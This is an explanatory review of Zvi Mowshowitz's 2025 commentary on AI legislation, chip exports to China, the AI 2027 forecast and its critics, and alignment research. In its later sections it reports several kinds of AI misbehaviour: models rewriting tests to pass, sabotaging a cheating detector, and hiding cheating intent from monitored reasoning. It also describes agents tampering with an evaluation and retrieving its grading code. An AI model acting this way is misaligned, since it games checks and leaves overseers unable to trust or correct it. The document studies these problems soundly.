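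The post included a forecast from OpenAI's o3-pro, which gave the bill a 65% chance of becoming law as written and a 15% chance of becoming law with negotiated amendments. It also included a prediction market's estimate of 57% for the two outcomes combined. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December after negotiating changes that weakened it, the outcome o3-pro had rated less likely.

California had already passed its own law, SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September. Most of it took effect on 1 January 2026. According to Wilson Sonsini's *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers* (2025), most of its duties fall on large frontier developers, which must publish how they plan to deal with catastrophic risks and report serious incidents. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation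 and compares the law with SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. Unlike SB 53, that bill would have required developers to be able to shut their models down and would have banned the release of unreasonably risky ones.

Mowshowitz later counted the two laws as modest successes. He wanted even weak transparency rules because, as he had argued in his post on Paris, governments must start gathering information early if they want to be able to intervene later. The laws may help them do so. But a $1 million penalty is small for companies of this size, so the laws' effect depends largely on whether the companies care about being caught.

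State officials also had the most influence over OpenAI's restructuring. A nonprofit controlled the company, which wanted to turn its business into a more conventional for-profit. Mowshowitz thought the terms OpenAI announced in May would rob the nonprofit on a historic scale, despite the company's promise to leave it in control. The attorneys general of California and Delaware negotiated better terms before OpenAI completed the change in October, and he credited them with winning the nonprofit more compensation and more meaningful oversight. He still called the result arguably the second-largest theft in history, after the Russian oligarchs' in the 1990s. That ranking depends on the value of the nonprofit's control, which is hard to establish because nobody had ever sold it.

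### Selling chips to the Gulf and to China

Export controls, the US limits on selling advanced AI chips abroad, took up more of his policy coverage as the year went on. On 12 May, the administration announced that it would rescind the diffusion rule, the Biden-era system for controlling chip exports worldwide. Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump’s AI Deals in the Gulf* describes the large chip deals that followed on Trump's tour of Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. Mowshowitz was sceptical, but in *America Makes AI Chip Diffusion Deal with UAE and KSA* he accepted that the deals could make sense if the security arrangements were strong and the Gulf could supply money and electricity that other places couldn't. The chips did not arrive quickly. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* explains that older rules still required government approval.

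Sales to China were a different matter. Three Nvidia chips came up in turn:

| Chip | Power compared with the H20 | Mowshowitz's view | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | Same | A mistake, but the chip was well behind the frontier | The US allowed sales in the summer, and China turned the chips down |
| B30A | More than 12 times | "Madness" | The administration did not approve sales |
| H200 | 6 times | Much worse than selling the H20, much less bad than the B30A | Trump approved sales on 8 December, with 25% of the revenue going to the US government |

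He argued that Chinese labs have talent and electricity but are short of computing power, as DeepSeek had repeatedly said of itself. China couldn't make up the shortage alone. In *Please Do Not Sell B30A Chips to China*, published in October, he quoted the researcher Saif Khan, whose sources put the output of Huawei, the main Chinese chipmaker, at 1% to 4% of America's AI chips that year. He also quoted the policy researcher Caleb Watney, who warned that selling Nvidia's B30A chips to China could turn an American lead of up to 31 times in computing power into a slight Chinese lead. These are the best and worst cases, so the actual effect would have depended on how many chips Nvidia sold.

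In December, in *Selling H200s to China Is Unwise and Unpopular*, Mowshowitz relied on estimates from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. The institute expected no Chinese chip to beat the H200 before the end of 2027. It estimated that Chinese labs could use H200s to build training supercomputers for about 50% more than Americans paid using newer chips. Nvidia could already sell every chip it made, so sales to China left fewer chips for American customers. CSIS's *Export Controls* reports that other analysts share this last worry.

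Sacks argued that America wins if the world builds on American technology. He saw a contest between "tech stacks", packages of chips, models and cloud services, and warned that Huawei would fill any gap Nvidia left. *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, makes the case for selling to China more fully. It argues that sales take money away from Chinese chipmakers, help pay for Nvidia's next generation of chips and keep China's leading labs dependent on American hardware. ITIF objected only to the 25% fee, which it thought would undermine these benefits.

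Mowshowitz called the stack a mirage. Anthropic runs its models on chips from Nvidia, Amazon and Google, and moving a model between chips usually reduces efficiency only a little. Chinese labs could therefore use Nvidia's chips to train and sell Chinese models, then switch to Huawei's when those were good enough. This is a strong reply to the claim that the sales would make Chinese labs dependent on American chips. He was less convincing when he wrote that the sales would have no effect at all on Chinese chipmaking. *Acceleration or Autonomy?*, by Angela Wang and Isabella Delach, describes a debate in China over whether companies should buy H200s, and China had already turned down the H20. If American chips posed no threat to Huawei, Beijing would have less reason to hesitate. But a government that limits purchases to protect its own industry is also unlikely to let its labs become dependent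 on American chips.

He sometimes read too much into share prices. In October he took a 9% rise in Nvidia's shares as a sign that traders expected big sales to China, though the same post lists several other announcements from that day, including $500 billion in expected revenue. When Trump approved H200 sales to China, the shares rose only about 1.3% and soon lost half of that, and this time Mowshowitz listed nine possible explanations.

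Other critics questioned the contest with China itself. One reader argued that trade gives both countries a reason to avoid war, and another saw no sign that China would be more reckless with AI than the United States. Nathan Labenz, the podcast host, has also doubted export controls because he worries that they deepen a rivalry between two countries that may need to cooperate on AI. Mowshowitz argued mostly in terms of beating China because that was the administration's stated goal. His own reasons included safety. He thought that if China caught up, both sides would panic and build faster, and America would be in a much weaker position to negotiate if it ever needed a deal.

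At the end of the year, Mowshowitz wrote that the administration had at first acted "generally wisely" on chip exports, including the H20. This has some basis, since the administration restricted H20 sales in April before reversing itself in the summer. But he was much harsher in May, when he wrote in ChinaTalk's *About That AI Middle East Deal* that the government's policies on chip exports and other matters seemed "determined to lose an AI race against China". His year-end account makes the decline in policy look steeper and blames it more on Sacks's growing influence.

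CSIS reports that the Commerce Department is now approving licences case by case for shipments to China of Nvidia's H200 and a chip from its rival AMD. How much computing power China gains therefore depends on how many licences the department grants. Mowshowitz had asked for limits on quantity if it was too late to stop the sales.

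## How his view of timelines and catastrophic risk changed

Mowshowitz cared about chip exports and safety laws because he thought AGI might arrive within years and would probably go badly. In April 2025, a group of forecasters called the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story of how that could happen. It follows an invented American company, OpenBrain, which uses each of its models to speed up work on the next. In early 2026, OpenBrain's algorithms improve 50% faster than they would without AI. Chinese spies steal its best model in February 2027. A month later, OpenBrain has a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, much faster and more cheaply. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies, but because of other bottlenecks its algorithms improve only four times as fast as they would without AI. By the end of 2027, AI is better than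 people at everything.

The story splits into two endings in mid-2027, when OpenBrain finds signs that its AI doesn't share its goals. In one, the company goes back to a model whose reasoning people can read, rebuilds from there, and humanity survives. In the other, it makes superficial fixes and keeps racing China, and everyone dies.

The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, used to work at OpenAI, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it more engaging. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, another author, explains that they wanted the story to be as plausible as such a detailed story could be. They later added a note saying that 2027 had been their most likely single year and that their median estimates were somewhat later.

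Mowshowitz's post *AI 2027* (2025) praised the research as far better than anything similar. He told readers that he wasn't a neutral reviewer, since he had commented on a draft, played a wargame version, and ranked the project first when recommending grants for a charitable fund. He left a full list of his disagreements for a post he said he might write later.

In his comments on the podcast interview about AI 2027, Mowshowitz said he thought the scenario's hopeful ending depended on lucky assumptions. Scott Alexander put p(doom) at about 20%, partly because AI might turn out aligned by default, but Mowshowitz was nearly certain this wouldn't happen. In the wargame, Mowshowitz's own group had done what the AIs advised, which he took as a sign that people could lose control without the AIs revolting.

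### What he accepted from the critics

In June, Titotal, a computational physicist who blogs under that pseudonym, criticized the code behind the scenario's dates in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. Titotal explains that one of the forecasters' two methods starts from METR's measure of how long a task AI can complete. The forecasters put this at 15 minutes in early 2025, for tasks that AI gets right 80% of the time, and assumed it was doubling every 4.5 months. They gave a roughly 40% probability to a "superexponential" curve, on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

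On that curve the doublings take 4.5 months, then 4.05, then about 3.65, and so on. Even an endless series of them adds up to a finite time:

4.5 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 45 months

The curve therefore reaches tasks of infinite length in under four years, wherever it starts. A Reddit user changed the starting point from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the full model still gave a median date of 2035 for the superhuman coder. Titotal also drew six curves that arguably fit METR's data. Some reached superhuman coding in about a year, and one never did.

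Mowshowitz went through the objections one by one in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*:

| Titotal's objection | Mowshowitz's answer |
|---|---|
| The model treats the 15 minutes and the 10% as certain | Agreed, but more uncertainty also makes faster progress possible |
| Labs now release models sooner after training them, which the forecasters wrongly took as a sign of acceleration | Agreed |
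| The model implies that algorithms now improve 66% faster than in 2022, but one forecaster's own estimate was 3% to 30% | Agreed, and the model needed reworking |
| The nanosecond test gives an absurd result | Agreed, but this matters only if the model starts long before AI could help with research |
| The second method guesses at the details of technology that doesn't exist yet | Largely agreed, though he doubted that it changed the main result much |
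| The superexponential curve fits past data badly | Suspicious, but the curve describes a change that is still to come |
| The forecasters fitted a curve to a research benchmark, then used their own guesses instead | They should have made this clear, but using judgement is legitimate |

He wrote that none of this changed the fundamental findings, only the dates. He argued that people have to make decisions about the future anyway, and that a rough forecast with stated reasons is better than a hunch. Titotal accepted rough models as an exercise but objected to people presenting them as rigorous research and basing life decisions on them.

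Titotal was right that the model's dates deserve little confidence, given how much Mowshowitz conceded. Titotal didn't refute the general idea that AI will speed up AI research, but neither of them had much data on it. One of Mowshowitz's readers also found a weakness in his point about uncertainty. Progress in the scenario was already so fast that real events could come at most a year sooner than in the scenario but could easily come many years later, so more uncertainty should push the expected date later.

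Kokotajlo's median forecast moved from 2027 to 2028, and Lifland's revised version of his preferred model gave 2030 for the superhuman coder. Mowshowitz said that the scenario had made him expect somewhat faster progress, but that his median was still substantially later than 2027.

### Why results on trend lengthened his timelines

By the autumn his timelines were longer again. He told The Cognitive Revolution that the chance of AGI in 2025 had fallen by a factor of ten or more in four months. He said the chances for 2026 and 2027 had also fallen quite a lot, but the chance for 2030 had hardly changed. This puzzled Nathan Labenz, the host, because the summer's results had been on trend or slightly ahead of it.

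Mowshowitz explained that the shortest timelines had always depended on surprises, such as another advance as big as reasoning models. An example with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance of a breakthrough over the summer. With a breakthrough, AGI by 2027 is 50% likely, and without one it is 10% likely. The forecast in spring is:

0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 10% = 18%

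If progress over the summer is only as expected, the forecast for 2025 drops to 10%, even though nothing has gone wrong. For 2030, the forecast might be 80% if progress is faster than expected and 60% if it isn't, so expected progress lowers it only from 64% to 60%. The reasoning is sound, though the 2025 forecast fell partly because the year was running out.

It is harder to say whether the summer's results were unsurprising. In July, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for the world's best high school students. Mowshowitz pointed out that they solved five of the six problems and scored nothing on the sixth. Problems three and six are normally the hardest, but problem three was unusually easy that year. Five perfect answers earned exactly the score needed for gold, so a model that lost a single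 point would have missed it.

Labenz thought the result was still important. Earlier tests of mathematics had mostly used questions with a single right answer, while olympiad answers are written proofs. Questions with a single right answer are easy to mark and therefore easy to train on. If models trained mainly on checkable answers could also write proofs, they might have learned to reason more generally.

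Mowshowitz answered that Google's earlier systems had already solved olympiad problems, but Labenz pointed out that those systems relied partly on symbolic software. Mowshowitz made a better argument from his own experience as a student, when he reached the last round before selection for the American team's training and, he believes, scored zero. He could rarely find the proofs that his stronger practice partners found, but he could usually check them. Because proofs are much easier to check than to produce, he argued, training on them was a smaller advance than Labenz supposed. He added that olympiad problems require only a small set of high school tools, which makes them very different from research.

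He interpreted the result of a programming contest that summer in a similar way. OpenAI's model came second to a human. It found a very good solution almost immediately but was poor at improving on it, and Mowshowitz thought it would have done worse in a longer contest.

After GPT-5 came out, Mowshowitz more or less ruled out another big jump from OpenAI in 2025, because he thought the company would have saved the name for a much stronger model if it had been about to release one. But GPT-5 was a weak test of whether bigger models would bring bigger gains. Labenz noted that it did about as well as GPT-4o at recalling obscure facts and much worse than GPT-4.5, which suggests that it wasn't an especially large model. Mowshowitz said the next real increase in scale was the main thing that could shorten his timelines again.

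### METR's trial of coding tools

*AI 2027* depends on AI making programmers and researchers faster. In July, METR published a randomised trial that tested this. It recruited 16 experienced open-source developers and gave them 246 real tasks from projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, METR decided at random whether the developer could use AI. When they could use AI, developers mostly chose the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

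Tasks took the developers 19% longer with AI. They had expected it to save 24% of their time, and afterwards believed it had saved 20%.

Mowshowitz praised METR for publishing an awkward result but warned against reading too much into it. He thought these projects were close to the worst case for AI, because the developers had a great deal of knowledge about the code that the models lacked. Most of the developers also had little practice with tools like Cursor, although they didn't clearly improve during the trial.

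The first explanation fits what he wrote in April, that AI barely helped with his main writing but sometimes made him ten times faster at unfamiliar things. But the trial also casts doubt on such estimates, because the developers were wrong about whether AI had helped them, even just after finishing the work. Much of the evidence that AI was speeding up AI research also came from people's impressions of their own speed.

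Mowshowitz saw AI starting to affect jobs, mainly for beginners. A company that expects not to need junior staff in three years has little reason to train them now, so entry-level hiring can fall well before total employment does. Labenz thought it was too early for studies of past data to show much either way. When talk of an AI bubble grew in the autumn, Mowshowitz accepted that share prices might fall but did not think the technology was overrated.

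### Why his p(doom) stayed near 70%

Mowshowitz thought longer timelines were good news because they gave the world more time to prepare, but he told Labenz that bad news had outweighed this. His p(doom) was still about 70%, if anything a little higher. He would not go to 80%, and said that giving two significant digits would be false precision.

Part of the bad news was American policy, including chip exports and the administration's hostility to wind and solar power. This is the weaker of his two reasons, because he didn't explain how expensive electricity would make extinction more likely, though it would hurt American AI companies.

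He also believed that reinforcement learning makes models less aligned, and labs were using more of it. In one familiar example, a model that can't fix a program rewrites it to report that every test has passed. People usually catch this, but Mowshowitz argued that a capable system will cheat only when it predicts that it won't be caught. As models get better at predicting what their checkers will notice, he argued, the remaining cheating will go undetected.

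Mowshowitz rejected "defence in depth", the hope that several imperfect safeguards will together stop what any one of them would miss. He expected that an AI clever enough to defeat one safeguard would defeat the others at about the same time.

Labenz expected bad behaviour to decline smoothly with each generation of models. Mowshowitz agreed that labs could suppress the specific faults they had identified, but thought this would get more fragile as the models and their tasks grew more complex. His argument implies that hardly any test of a model could lower his p(doom), since bad behaviour would be a warning and good behaviour might be concealment. He partly admitted a similar problem when he said that critics could call it cheating to count every unexpected harm as something he had predicted.

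### Emergent misalignment

In February, a team that included the researcher Owain Evans published an experiment in which they gave GPT-4o further training on 6,000 coding examples. In these examples, an assistant added security holes to a program without telling the user. The team then asked the model about subjects other than coding, and about 20% of its answers to a selected set of questions were now misaligned. These included dangerous advice and praise for the idea of AI enslaving humanity. The team called this emergent misalignment.

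The model seems to have generalized from the deceit in the training examples. In a control experiment, the user in those examples asked for insecure code for a class on security, and the model learned to write the same code but didn't behave maliciously elsewhere. Mowshowitz interpreted this as a model trained to do villainous things starting to act like a villain in general.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is usually more pessimistic than Mowshowitz, thought this was possibly the best AI news of the year so far. If bad traits occur together, good ones may too, so training a model to be good in some ways could make it good in others.

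The experiment doesn't show that reinforcement learning harms alignment, because the team trained the model by having it imitate examples. Better evidence came in November, after the interview. Anthropic let a model learn to cheat during reinforcement learning on coding tasks and found that it became worse in other ways. When asked to work on a tool for detecting such cheating, it tried to sabotage the tool 12% of the time. When Anthropic told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it still cheated, but the other problems mostly disappeared. These results support Mowshowitz's claim about the danger and suggest that the harm depends on how labs do the training as well as how much they do.

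### The "most forbidden technique"

People can check a reasoning model's written thoughts for signs of cheating. In March, OpenAI published an experiment in which it penalised a model whenever these thoughts showed an intention to cheat. The model behaved better at first, but later went back to cheating and no longer mentioned it in its written thoughts.

Mowshowitz called training of this kind "the most forbidden technique". He compared it to reading a boy's journal and punishing him whenever he writes that he plans to steal cookies. The boy soon learns to keep his plans out of the journal, and may also conclude that his parents are spying on him in other ways. Mowshowitz held that developers could use any method of looking inside a model to detect problems and do research, but should never let the results feed back into training.

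The rule is hard to follow strictly because, as Labenz pointed out, reinforcement learning can make a model's reasoning drift into odd phrases or switch languages, and the obvious fix is to reward readable reasoning. DeepSeek had done this with r1 by rewarding the model for sticking to one language. Mowshowitz wanted reasoning that people could both read and trust, but he accepted that these aims conflict. He feared that training for readability would produce English sentences that no longer meant what they appeared to mean.

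Another experiment Evans worked on shows this fear is plausible. A model with a preference for owls produced sequences of numbers, and a second model trained on those sequences developed the same preference, although they contained no reference to owls. The effect appeared only when both models came from the same base model. Mowshowitz thought the preference spread because each concept in a model is linked to many unrelated ones, so traces of it can appear anywhere in the model's output.

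Readable reasoning also matters to the plot of *AI 2027*. In March 2027, OpenBrain's models begin to think in streams of numbers instead of words, which makes them more capable and much harder to monitor. The AI Futures Project wrote that if the real models still reasoned mostly in honest English by then, the story would be considerably more hopeful. Mowshowitz wanted labs to give up methods that make reasoning unreadable, no matter how much efficiency they lost.

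### Where he differed from Yudkowsky and Soares

In September, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that developers can't choose exactly which goals an AI system acquires in training, and that a superintelligence with slightly wrong goals would pursue them using resources that people need to live. They therefore want an international ban on building superintelligence.

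In his review, Mowshowitz agreed with the central claim, except that he would add "probably" before "dies". He had supported much milder regulation, mostly transparency, liability and more expertise in government.

The conversation with Labenz shows the reason for the "probably". The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares work, often says that you won't hit the moon with a rocket you don't know how to aim. Mowshowitz hoped that developers could build a system that tries to find the target and corrects its own course. Each generation of AI would try to make the next one better than itself, because good values would decay a little with every copy if each generation only tried to preserve them.

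He knew that this meant letting AI do much of the work of alignment, which safety researchers had warned against for decades, but he thought there was no time for anything else. He also told listeners not to trust his ideas here, since he isn't a machine learning expert. The other 30% therefore depends on a hope that he could describe only loosely, and the evidence for it is much weaker than the evidence he gave for the dangers.

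### Claude Opus 4.5 and the forecast for 2026

In November, Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-backed group had used Claude Code to do most of the work in a spying campaign against about 30 organisations. By the end of December, Mowshowitz was using Claude Opus 4.5 to write small programs whenever something about a website annoyed him, although he still said that he didn't code. He predicted that agents would improve greatly in 2026, in coding and other areas. He didn't expect the world to become truly strange that year, but he wouldn't rule it out.

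He was right about the leaps. When the ARC Prize Foundation released *ARC-AGI-3* in March 2026, the best models scored under 1% on the test, which puts AI agents in unfamiliar interactive environments. In November, Mowshowitz reported in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 79% on the test's standard setup.

The advances in mathematics were even more striking. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026) that about 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours. In November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and the Lean community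 certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). In his post *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Mowshowitz quotes Alpöge as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

Labenz was closer to the truth about the IMO. Mowshowitz was right that the IMO was a long way from research mathematics, but AI went from one to the other in the 16 months from July 2025 to November 2026. His point about checking proofs has held up better, since a computer could check the whole Riemann proof. This doesn't settle whether he was right to cut the odds of AGI in 2026 and 2027, because AGI has to do most intellectual work, not only mathematics. But by his own rule, surprises this large are a reason to shorten timelines again.

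Later events have also supported his worries about cheating. According to an OpenAI account that he quoted in *AI #195* (November 2026), in July five agents ran commands on the company's research computers, changed an evaluation's settings and retrieved its private grading code.
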